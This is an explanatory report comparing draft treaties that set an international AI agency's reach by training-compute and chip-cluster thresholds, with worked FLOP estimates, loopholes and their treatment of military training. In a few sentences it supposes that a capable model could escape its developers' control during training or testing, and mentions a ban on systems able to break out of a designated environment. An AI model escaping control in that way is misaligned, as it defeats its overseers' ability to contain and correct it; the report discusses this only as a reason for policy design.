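# Draft treaties that define an international AI agency's authority by computing power, and how they treat military and government training

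## What it means to define a treaty's reach by computing power

Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers and campaign groups published draft treaties and plans for the international control of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The drafts follow the model of arms control, in which states accept limits on what they build and inspectors check that they comply. Most of the drafts regulate a training run, the long computation that turns data into a working AI model, once it uses more than a stated amount of computing power. Some apply a similar rule to any site that holds more than a stated number of AI chips. Governments, armed forces and intelligence agencies can run such computations too, so the wording of these limits determines how much state activity an international agency could see or stop.

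OpenAI, a company that such rules would bind, published an early version of the idea in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a short post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post proposed an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have authority over "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold", and it could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The post gave no figure for the threshold and left open whether it should be based on capability or computing power.

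Two papers have since set out the idea as treaty articles. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains a draft "Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence", referred to here as the 2023 compute-cap treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a longer text, referred to here as the MIRI agreement, which was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that expects human extinction if anyone uses present methods to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

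### What the rule could turn on

An international AI agency needs a rule that determines which projects it has authority over. The rule could depend on what a project is for, what the finished system can do, who is building the system, or how much computation the project uses.

Some arms control agreements define what they cover by purpose. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which Scher and colleagues discuss as a precedent, covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The designer's intention is a poor guide for a general-purpose AI model, because one training run can produce a system that both translates contracts and finds vulnerabilities in a power company's software, and the developer may not have decided which use matters more. Article II of the MIRI agreement avoids this problem by presuming that any AI development which breaks the agreement's limits without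 authorisation aims to create superintelligence. An inspector who finds an oversized training run therefore does not need evidence of what its developers intended.

A capability test comes closest to the underlying worry, and both draft treaties contain one. Miotti would have states ban human-level AI and superintelligence, whatever their size. Scher and colleagues at MIRI define superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can apply that definition to a half-finished model, or test it conclusively without risking the catastrophe. They write that they would prefer to limit training by capability, but that no one can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it exists. Both drafts therefore state their goal in terms of capability but use a computing-power threshold to regulate training in practice.

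A rule about developers would name or describe the companies or states it binds. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) partly does this by setting separate duties for nuclear-weapon states. ICT4Peace (2026), a foundation that works on technology and peace, adapts another model from banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on shared standards only for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. For AI, ICT4Peace drops the list of institutions and applies its binding rules to systems above a combined compute-and-capability threshold. That seems the right choice for a treaty concerned with secret projects, because a list of known developers would omit new entrants and defence ministries' undeclared programmes.

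The remaining option is a quantitative limit, which also has precedents in arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the displacement of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite both and argue that a numerical cap avoids disputes about what qualitative language means.

### Jurisdiction in three senses

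A computing-power threshold determines which training runs are large enough for a treaty to cover. Whose runs are covered depends on the word "jurisdiction" in the drafts and on what each party (a state that has joined) promises to do. The drafts involve three kinds of authority.

Article IV of the MIRI agreement commits each party not to conduct training above the limit. This binds the state itself, which on an ordinary reading includes its army and intelligence services. The same sentence obliges each party "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct such training, which covers people and firms subject to its law, such as technology companies, universities and defence contractors. Article V regulates facilities. Each party must ensure that every large cluster of AI chips within its jurisdiction is in a declared, monitored site, regardless of who owns the chips or what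 they are computing. Miotti's treaty has a simpler facility rule, under which states report the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced hardware.

A military laboratory could fall under the first rule as an arm of the state, under the third as a building full of chips, or under both. Its contractor falls most clearly under the second. If a draft contained only the second rule, states could dispute whether a ministry of defence is an "entity" that the state "permits" to do things. In every case, the state bears the obligation, and the agency's inspectors enter with its consent.

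### Counting a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Chip speed is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it runs at that speed for a week (604,800 seconds), it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Rules about training runs use the total, while rules about data centres usually use the speed. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes both a training licence for developers above a certain number of FLOP and a compute licence for data centres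 above a certain number of FLOP/s.

For most large language models a short formula gives the total to a fair approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training text). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to find how the parameters should change takes about twice as many, or four more.

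DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a good worked example because its developer published the inputs. DeepSeek (2024) report 14.8 trillion training tokens and 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any one token. (The model is a "mixture of experts": it consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them.) The active parameters are the ones that do arithmetic, so:

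6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher and colleagues put the same model at 3 × 10²⁴, roughly three times the level at which their agreement would prohibit training. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times the correct figure.

An outsider can check the figure of 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations against the hardware used. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for the main training run, or about 9.6 billion chip-seconds, which means each chip would have averaged some 340 trillion operations per second. The related H100, which has the same rated arithmetic speed, can reach 990 trillion in the common 16-bit format. Chips in use always fall well short of their rating, so the operation count is consistent with the chip-hours. Even without seeing the model, an inspector could conclude from the chip-hours alone that the run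 used at most about 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice that in the faster 8-bit format that DeepSeek used for part of the work.

### Why the drafters settled on compute

Compute can be estimated before a training run starts, which matters most to authors who want to prevent a system from existing. A developer knows the planned size of the model and its data, and has good reason to work out the compute in advance because the cost of the run depends on it. A regulator can ask for the same estimate. Scher and colleagues need a test that works at this stage because they want development to stop before anyone has trained a dangerous model. Afterwards, they argue, governments would have to control how people run the model as well as how they train new ones, which would take far more intrusive measures.

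Compute is also a single number that outsiders can verify without learning much else. Heim and Koessler point out that a cloud provider can monitor how much computation a customer uses without access to the model's design or training data. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a more ambitious version, "attested training", which produces a cryptographic proof of the code, data and amount of compute that went into a model. For secret military projects, this limited disclosure could in principle be the most attractive property of compute as a measure, because a state might agree to reveal the size of a training run but not its purpose.

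Chips are also easier to track than algorithms, which can leave a country on a memory stick. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, and few firms can make them. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement from May 2026, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's machines come exclusively from the Dutch firm ASML. An agency that monitors these few companies can track new chips from the factory onwards.

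The scarcity of chips is a separate issue from cost, though. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for less than two months and values the main run at $5.3 million in rented chip time, excluding earlier research and experiments. That is too much for a hobbyist but trivial for a defence ministry, so a compute limit restrains a government only if somebody is counting its chips.

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but would give them a smaller role than the treaty drafters do. They want a threshold to be an "initial filter" that selects models for closer examination, with tests of each model then determining what precautions its developer must take. Other things being equal, they think stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds. Existing law mostly fits this advice. The European Union's AI Act attaches duties such as notification and model evaluation to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and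 a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The two treaty texts set a ban, the strictest possible requirement, at a lower threshold than either. For US regulation, OpenAI have meanwhile moved towards judging models by capability, and in a later policy page call for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation".

Whether a compute threshold should serve as a filter or a prohibition depends on whether it is safe to train a model first and test it afterwards. If it is, the filter is the better design, because it spares large models that turn out to be harmless. If a sufficiently capable model could escape its developers' control during training or testing, an examination comes too late, and the prohibition has to rest on the compute threshold alone, crude as it is. Heim and Koessler allow precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided that regulators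 can lift them once they prove unnecessary. The halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind may last decades, which would require a very broad reading of that allowance.

Operations are counted the same way whether the training is for a chatbot, a weather model or a system that selects targets. A limit on compute can therefore be purpose-blind, meaning that it applies whatever the training is for and whoever does it, whether civilian, military or intelligence. But a treaty could set the same limit and add a national-security exclusion, a clause that takes defence or security activities out of its scope. Miotti's treaty rules out such an exclusion by prohibiting "civilian or military" development above the limit. A treaty can also take purpose into account through exceptions, as in the MIRI agreement, which lets its technical body authorise larger runs for activities such as medical technology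 and self-driving vehicles.

### The drafts

Besides the two treaty texts, four proposals from 2023 to 2025 build on a compute limit or come close to it. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), an international organisation that would oversee a moratorium on AI development above a certain amount of compute. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at about human level across many tasks.) ControlAI's three-phase plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), begins with national laws to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and then adds international institutions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and then proposes a conditional AI safety treaty. Under this treaty, a compute threshold triggers audits, and development may continue unless the auditors find the risk too high. The Existential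 Risk Observatory, a non-profit, presented the proposal in *New AI safety treaty paper out*. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* works through an example that starts with a pause by the US government and caps both training and the speed at which finished models run.

| Text | Date and authors | Form | Aim | Body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | October 2023; Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis | Policy paper | Halt above a compute limit | The consortium itself |
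| 2023 compute-cap treaty | November 2023; Andrea Miotti with Akash Wasil | Treaty of 14 articles | Halt above one limit, regulation above a lower one | None at first; parties promise to negotiate an agency |
| *A Narrow Path* | 2024; ControlAI | Plan in three phases | Halt to superintelligence, with licences for other advanced AI | International institutions in the second phase |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | March 2025; Existential Risk Observatory | Review paper with a treaty proposal | Audit, with a power to pause | A network of national AI safety institutes |
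| *Keep the Future Human* | 2025; Anthony Aguirre | Essay with technical appendices | Cap on training and running, with licences below it | US licensing first, with a role for an international agency |
| MIRI agreement | November 2025; Scher and colleagues | Treaty of 15 articles with commentary | Halt above one limit, approval and monitoring above a lower one | An Executive Council (initially the United States and China) and a Coalition Technical Body |

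The difference in form affects how much an omission means. If an essay does not mention armies, its author may have left the point for lawyers to settle, but the same omission in a treaty article would have legal consequences. Even the full texts are provisional. Scher and colleagues call theirs an illustrative example, leave many details to unwritten annexes, and expect that in practice its contents would be split among several agreements. A nearly identical version, titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

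No state has adopted any of these proposals, and no governments have begun negotiating one. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI sketches a route that begins with steps well short of a treaty. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking AI chips at home. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate verifiable limits on training only after these steps.

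## How the drafts count training and where they draw the lines

The drafts all measure training in FLOP, but their limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁷, a factor of a million. Some limits are ban thresholds, above which a draft prohibits training. Others are oversight thresholds, above which a developer must get permission, accept monitoring or at least file a report. Aguirre proposes the highest limit, 10²⁷, in the chapter *How to not build AGI* of *Keep the Future Human*, and applies it to a worked example in the *Appendixes*.

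The table lists the thresholds in ascending order. It converts each one into chip time and money at the rate DeepSeek achieved with its V3 model, about 807,000 chip-hours and $1.6 million per 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule that begins there | Chip-hours | Rental cost | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2023 compute-cap treaty: regulation | 800 | $1,600 | 24 minutes |
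| 10²² | MIRI agreement: approval and monitoring | 8,000 | $16,000 | 4 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI agreement: ban on post-training (further training after a model's first large run) | 81,000 | $160,000 | 39 hours |
| 10²⁴ | 2023 compute-cap treaty and MIRI agreement: ban | 810,000 | $1.6 million | 16 days |
| 10²⁵ | ControlAI's brief: training licence; *Keep the Future Human*: registration | 8.1 million | $16 million | 5 months |
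| 10²⁷ | *Keep the Future Human*: ban | 810 million | $1.6 billion | 45 years |

DeepSeek's engineers were unusually efficient, so another team might well pay more, but the relative costs of larger and smaller runs would be the same. Any defence ministry could afford a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy 100,000 chips for about eleven months, which few governments could manage, and it would be hard for any of them to hide.

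The compute threshold therefore determines which state programmes the ban affects. Suppose an intelligence agency wants to train its own language model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens of text. The formula 6 × N × D gives almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in both treaty texts. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, the agency could train a model using a thousand times as much compute.

Other proposals fall between these extremes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* lists several, including a treaty blueprint by Tolga Bilge that would reserve development above 10²³ for a joint international laboratory and prohibit it above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Robert Trager and colleagues, whose scheme covers civilian AI, suggest a threshold of 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. According to the review, proposals for international agreements generally set lower thresholds than national laws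 do.

### Why these numbers

The 2023 treaty gives no reasons for its two figures. Miotti (2025) does give reasons for the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, in *Taking control*, a policy paper first published in October 2023. He describes that figure as "around the size of ChatGPT". He cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1998 extrapolated the growth of computing power and expected machines to match the human brain in the 2020s. He adds that GPT-4 already scored at the 90th percentile on the US bar exam, and that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, saw a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. His last reason is that most AI development uses far less than 10²⁴ FLOP, so a cap there would not affect it.

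These are reasons to expect danger soon and to want a low cap, but they would support 10²³ or 10²⁵ about as well. Moravec's forecast concerns how fast computers run, and Miotti does not convert it into a total for training. The paper also twice states the trade-off backwards, warning that a threshold set too low would let someone build human-level AI. (A low threshold blocks more training. The danger he has in mind comes from a high one.)

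Neither document explains the oversight threshold of 10²¹ operations. One modern AI chip could reach it in about five weeks at DeepSeek's rate, and training a billion-parameter model on about 170 billion tokens would also reach it. The treaty would require a university group or a small army research unit training at that level to show that it follows "appropriate regulations and safeguards", which could include risk assessments and outside audits.

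Scher and colleagues call their three figures best guesses. They prefer to err on the low side because, they argue, nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and the harm from setting the limit too high would be massive. They expect models trained with fewer than 10²⁴ operations to be safe with the algorithms of mid-2025, but they also want a margin for better algorithms, which produce more capable models from the same number of operations. Their limit would prohibit training runs of a size that companies had already carried out by 2025. They cite two precedents from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads.

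They based the oversight threshold of 10²² on the hardware ordinary people own. They calculate that 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach it, so a hobbyist is unlikely to cross it by accident. This assumes the chips run at their full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. At the rate DeepSeek achieved, it would take three weeks, which gives hobbyists more room than they calculated. Models of this size have so far seemed harmless. By monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the agreement's technical body would learn how much capability developers can now get from a medium-sized run.

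In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre can accept a cap a thousand times higher than Scher and colleagues' because he intends it only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. He concedes that a compute limit, "unless it is quite low", would probably not prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He leaves such systems to safety regulation and strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system does, whether or not the developer was careless. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, because they fear that such a system would quickly lead to superintelligence.

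Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷, Aguirre's plan would probably restrain companies more than armies, because a company that faces ruinous lawsuits has a strong reason to hold back, while a state laboratory has much less to fear from its own courts. The two treaties apply a flat ban across the same range.

ControlAI's brief sets the threshold for its training licence at 10²⁵ FLOP, the same figure as in the EU's AI Act, without arguing for it. This is ten thousand times higher than the oversight threshold in Miotti's treaty, even though Miotti works at ControlAI. The brief partly offsets the difference by prohibiting certain capabilities at any size, such as breaking out of a designated environment or improving other AI systems.

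*International Agreements on AI Safety* reports that in *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI prefers compute to parameter count because outsiders can monitor compute more easily, but that it also sees promise in limits on the amount and quality of training data. Heim and Koessler are more doubtful about data limits because nobody has an objective, standard way to measure either amount or quality. PauseAI would add parameter count and a forecast of whether the model will exceed GPT-4, though it admits that such forecasts are hard to make and to enforce.

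### Which operations count

Computers can store a fraction in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Numbers with fewer bits are less exact but faster to process. Because training tolerates small errors, AI developers have moved from 32-bit to 16-bit and increasingly to 8-bit formats. A treaty that counts operations has to specify how much an operation in each format counts.

Miotti's treaty defines floating-point operations only as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations", which can be read in at least three ways. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, illustrates how much these readings differ. For simplicity, suppose that all of those operations were 8-bit (in reality, most of the heavy arithmetic was).

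Read literally, the treaty counts only 32-bit operations. DeepSeek-V3's total would then be close to zero, and the treaty would permit it and almost every other large model of recent years. A second reading converts shorter formats to 32-bit equivalents by length, so four 8-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation. That puts DeepSeek-V3's total at about 8 × 10²³, just under the limit. A third reading counts every operation as one whatever its format, as researchers usually do when they report training compute, and puts the model at more than three times the limit.

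A court would probably reject the literal reading because it would defeat the treaty's purpose, but the treaty doesn't guarantee any court a role. Under Article XII, states that disagree about the meaning of the text consult each other and settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. A government that wanted to keep a military model trained in 8-bit arithmetic could insist on converting operations by bit length, which is a defensible reading, and the other parties would have no agreed body to overrule it.

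Scher and colleagues close this gap in Article II of the MIRI agreement by counting each run in two ways, in 16-bit equivalents and as plain operations in whatever format the developer used. The higher total applies. The article does not say how to convert operations to 16-bit equivalents, but its definition of chip capacity multiplies speed by the bit length of the numbers, so the same method seems natural here. By that method, an 8-bit run has half as many 16-bit equivalents as operations, so the plain count applies, and switching from 16-bit to shorter numbers does not lower a developer's total. DeepSeek-V3's total is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

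The agreement gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. Each 32-bit operation counts as two, so a run that used only 32-bit arithmetic would break the ban after 5 × 10²³ operations. Each 64-bit operation counts as four, which lowers the limit to 2.5 × 10²³ for a run that used only 64-bit arithmetic. Language models rarely need such precision, but some scientific models do. A navy that trained a weather model in 32-bit arithmetic would be allowed half as many operations as an intelligence service that trained a chatbot in 8-bit, unless the navy obtained one of the agreement's exceptions for safe applications.

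The two definitions also differ on integer arithmetic. Miotti's covers only floating-point operations, so training with integers would fall outside it on a strict reading. The MIRI agreement uses the term FLOP but counts "mathematical operations", which is broad enough to include integer operations. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre leaves such details to standards organisations and suggests that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology write an accounting standard first and that international bodies follow.

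### Whether successive runs add up

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest, and gives the model its general abilities from a huge body of text. Post-training follows, and includes methods such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only pre-training or also include post-training and even the computation used to run the finished model. If a treaty does not add the stages together, a state can divide one large run into several small ones.

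*Keep the Future Human* has the most explicit rule for counting training compute. It includes every computation that could have affected the final model, from data preparation to the last round of fine-tuning. If an army uses 10²² FLOP to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3, the resulting model's training compute is 3.31 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the original training counts too.

The rule also covers distillation, in which developers train a small model on the answers of a larger one. The large model's compute is added to the small model's total, so a model trained with 10²² FLOP on the answers of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would count as slightly more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The cap also applies to the combined compute of everything that contributes to a model's output. Two models of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP that work together on an answer would exceed it, even though each is legal alone.

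The rule closes the obvious loopholes but requires a demanding audit. Each piece of training data must be traced back through the models that produced it to a point where a human made a significant change, and much of the text on the internet now comes from AI models. An inspector would need to know where the data came from as well as the size of the run. That is a serious problem for a classified project, because a list of the models that wrote its training data could reveal what the project is for.

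Aguirre makes one exception. If developers train several models and a person chooses the best, the discarded ones do not count. This is reasonable for ordinary experiments, but a well-funded state programme could use many times 10²⁷ FLOP on trial models and keep one just below the cap. The MIRI agreement is stricter because its definition of a training run includes large-scale searches for the best training settings, if the searches change the model's parameters.

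The MIRI agreement is weaker, however, on adding up separate runs. Scher and colleagues apply each threshold to a single "training run", meaning any computational process that adjusts an AI's parameters, and neither Article II nor Article IV adds together successive runs on one model. A laboratory could post-train a model a hundred times using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time, an amount that needs no report or approval. It would have used 9 × 10²³ FLOP in total, nine times the post-training limit, without violating the wording of either article.

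The definition of a training run offers a partial defence against splitting one run into several. Its examples include "iterative self-play or curriculum training", in which a model learns over many rounds or from progressively harder material. An inspector could argue that a hundred planned rounds on the same model are also one process. The laboratory would reply that it finished each round before it decided on the next. Article V already forbids states to split up chip clusters so that they fall below the agreement's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and a similar rule for training runs would settle the dispute.

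The gap matters more for runs below 10²², because no one has to report them to the inspectors. Each run above 10²² needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could refuse if they saw that the same model was being submitted for the fifth time.

Scher and colleagues explain in their commentary that the separate limit on post-training is meant for models that existed before the agreement, but the definition in Article II covers any training run after a model's pre-training. Read literally, the draft would let a developer pre-train a new model with 7 × 10²³ FLOP in one run, but prohibit it from pre-training with 5 × 10²³ FLOP and then adding 2 × 10²³ FLOP of reinforcement learning, even though the total is the same. Negotiators would presumably bring the definition into line with the commentary.

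Miotti's 2023 treaty applies its limits to systems. Article II bases the thresholds on "the compute required to develop artificial intelligence systems", which naturally includes every stage of development. But the treaty has no rule for counting compute, and it leaves unclear whether a fine-tuned copy is a new system or the old one. The word "required" is also ambiguous. A ministry that had used 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could argue that its system required less than the limit because a more skilful team would have needed only 9 × 10²³.

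ControlAI's brief avoids the addition problem by requiring anyone who builds an application on a licensed model to get a separate application licence. The regulator grants this licence automatically if the changes do not make the model significantly more capable. The regulator therefore has to judge capability, which the compute thresholds in the two treaties were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Models that already exist

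Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The number must be higher now, since no limit has been in force since then. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they estimated that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both figures are a few times the ban threshold in the two treaties and about one two-hundredth of the cap in *Keep the Future Human*.

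The developers of both models have published the models' weights (the trained parameters, which anyone can download and run), and outsiders can estimate the models' training compute fairly well. Too little is public about many other models to estimate theirs confidently, so it is hard to say how many exceed 10²⁵ or whether any has passed 10²⁷. Public data would also omit any model that a government had trained in secret.

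Miotti's 2023 treaty would ban every model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Article II obliges each state to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of these models for both civilian and military purposes, and no clause exempts models that existed before the treaty. A company would have to withdraw a chatbot built on such a model. An air force would have to delete one that it had downloaded and adapted for intelligence analysis, and allies could not share such models with each other.

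Miotti's treaty does not specify how states would dispose of these models. It has no list of models to delete, no deadline for deletion and no procedure to confirm it, although it would enter into force only 60 days after the second ratification. The Washington Naval Treaty, by contrast, listed by name the ships that each power had to scrap. Deletion would be hard to confirm in any case, because copies are easy to store. At 8 bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. Inspectors who watched an air force erase one copy would have no way to know whether another existed.

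Because the ban covers possession, any later change to the threshold would also apply to models already trained. The parties are to review the threshold every year and expect to lower it as algorithms improve. If they lowered it to 10²³, governments would have to give up models they had trained lawfully the year before. A state that relied on such a model for its defence would have a strong motive to resist the reduction.

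Scher and colleagues accept that existing models will remain in use. They argue that governments could not stop people from running these models, because so many developers have published the weights, but that large modifications need enough hardware for governments to notice. The MIRI agreement therefore lets existing models run on monitored chips and counts any further training of them as post-training, which it limits to 10²³ FLOP.

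That limit allows considerable military adaptation of existing models. Fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 on 45 billion tokens, roughly the text of 340,000 books, takes about 10²² FLOP. An army could train the model on an archive of that size without telling anyone, and on ten times as much with the inspectors' approval. Under *Keep the Future Human*, the army would also have to account for the original training, but the total would be far below the cap. The 2023 treaty would prohibit the army from having the model.

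The limit would constrain more ambitious work. DeepSeek built R1, which reasons through a problem step by step before it answers, by further training V3. Rough estimates of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 and about 4 × 10²⁴ for R1 suggest that the additional training took several times 10²³. If so, the agreement would prevent a defence laboratory from giving another old model similar further training in a single run.

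A rule that spares existing models also favours whoever has the best ones when it takes effect. Governments that expected the agreement would have a reason to finish their largest training runs beforehand, and they could keep using the resulting models throughout the halt. The 2023 treaty gives them no such reason, because it would outlaw those models too.

The cut-off date would also be hard to enforce, because a state could secretly train a large model after the agreement took effect and claim it was older. Model files do not carry a reliable date, so inspectors would have to look for evidence in chip records, electricity bills or the training data, where a reference to a later event would show that the model was trained after the cut-off.

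*Keep the Future Human* also restricts finished models, although the pause at the start of its worked example covers only new training runs. Its safety tiers prohibit training or deploying any model above 10²⁷ FLOP until an international agreement lifts the cap. They apply the same prohibition to any system that runs faster than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, roughly the rated speed of 100,000 H100 chips. A government could therefore train a model legally but break the rules by running it on too large a scale.

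## Rules triggered by the number of chips in one place

A limit on training applies only when somebody trains a model, and other states can rarely detect this from outside. They have a better chance of finding and counting the chips, so several of the drafts add a rule about hardware that applies even when the chips are idle.

### The MIRI definition

Article II of the MIRI agreement applies this rule to a "covered chip cluster", meaning any set of AI chips with a combined capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an Nvidia H100, which the article sets at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if separate machines exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work over a network on the same task.

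AI servers commonly hold eight chips. Two H100 servers in one building have exactly 16 chips and fall outside the definition, but three, an example Scher and colleagues give, meet it. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) puts a server with eight of Nvidia's later B200 chips at about 18 H100-equivalents, so one such server is a covered cluster.

If an intelligence agency rents eight H100s in a commercial data centre, those chips become part of a covered cluster once the other tenants have nine in total. But the article doesn't say how close together chips must be to count as co-located. An army with 16 H100s in each of three buildings on a base, and no fast link between the buildings, could claim to have three exempt clusters. Other states would have to show that the army had split up a larger cluster to evade the rule, which Article V forbids.

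In April 2026 MIRI added a limit on memory because the original wording made it too easy to spread a secret training run over many small clusters. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (MIRI, 2026) sets the limit at 1,280 gigabytes, the total memory of 16 H100s. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so ten of them now exceed the limit. MIRI estimates that a secret run at the scale of leading models now costs nearly twice as much and requires five times as many sites.

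### Why sixteen

The figure of 16 is tied to the agreement's limits on training. An H100 is rated at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues assume that developers achieve half of that in practice, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that speed, the largest exempt cluster reaches the oversight threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and the ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years, or nearly six years at DeepSeek's rate. It can therefore complete a run that requires approval, but Scher and colleagues consider a prohibited run on it "somewhat impractical".

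The margin is much smaller for post-training, which the agreement bans above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s reach that limit in 73 days, or about seven months at DeepSeek's rate. A defence laboratory could break the ban with hardware it never has to declare, by downloading a published model small enough to train in the cluster's memory and training it further. Scher and colleagues accept that the chip limit may have to fall, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents, which would double these times.

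### Other hardware limits

*Keep the Future Human* caps the computing power used to run a model at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s, so it does not limit how many chips an owner can keep in one place. A government could house 300,000 H100s in one complex and stay within the cap by running several smaller systems whose outputs do not feed into one another.

Aguirre's rule for hardware applies to clusters of at least 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 1,010 H100s with high-speed links. Chips in these clusters would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and would send it data about their activity. Chipmakers would have to build this control into their products. Aguirre's worked example makes no exception for chips sold to armed forces.

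*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists two limits on computing speed for ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*: a licence requirement above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and a prohibition above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, was far more permissive. It required reports on single data centres with a capacity of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and networking of 100 gigabits per second, according to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*.

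The table converts each limit into a number of H100s and shows how long those chips would take to perform 10²⁴ FLOP at their full 16-bit speed.

| Rule | Limit | H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement: declaration and monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*: licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 116 days |
| *Keep the Future Human*: remote governor | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 12 days |
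| *A Narrow Path*: prohibition | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 28 hours |
| *Keep the Future Human*: cap on running a model | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 2023 US executive order: report | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 2.8 hours |

A treaty that bans training above a low compute threshold also needs a low hardware limit. If the MIRI agreement exempted clusters of up to 1,000 H100s, a government could break the training ban in under two weeks at a site it did not have to declare. Aguirre can set a limit of that size because his ban begins at 10²⁷ FLOP, which 1,010 H100s would take 32 years to reach.

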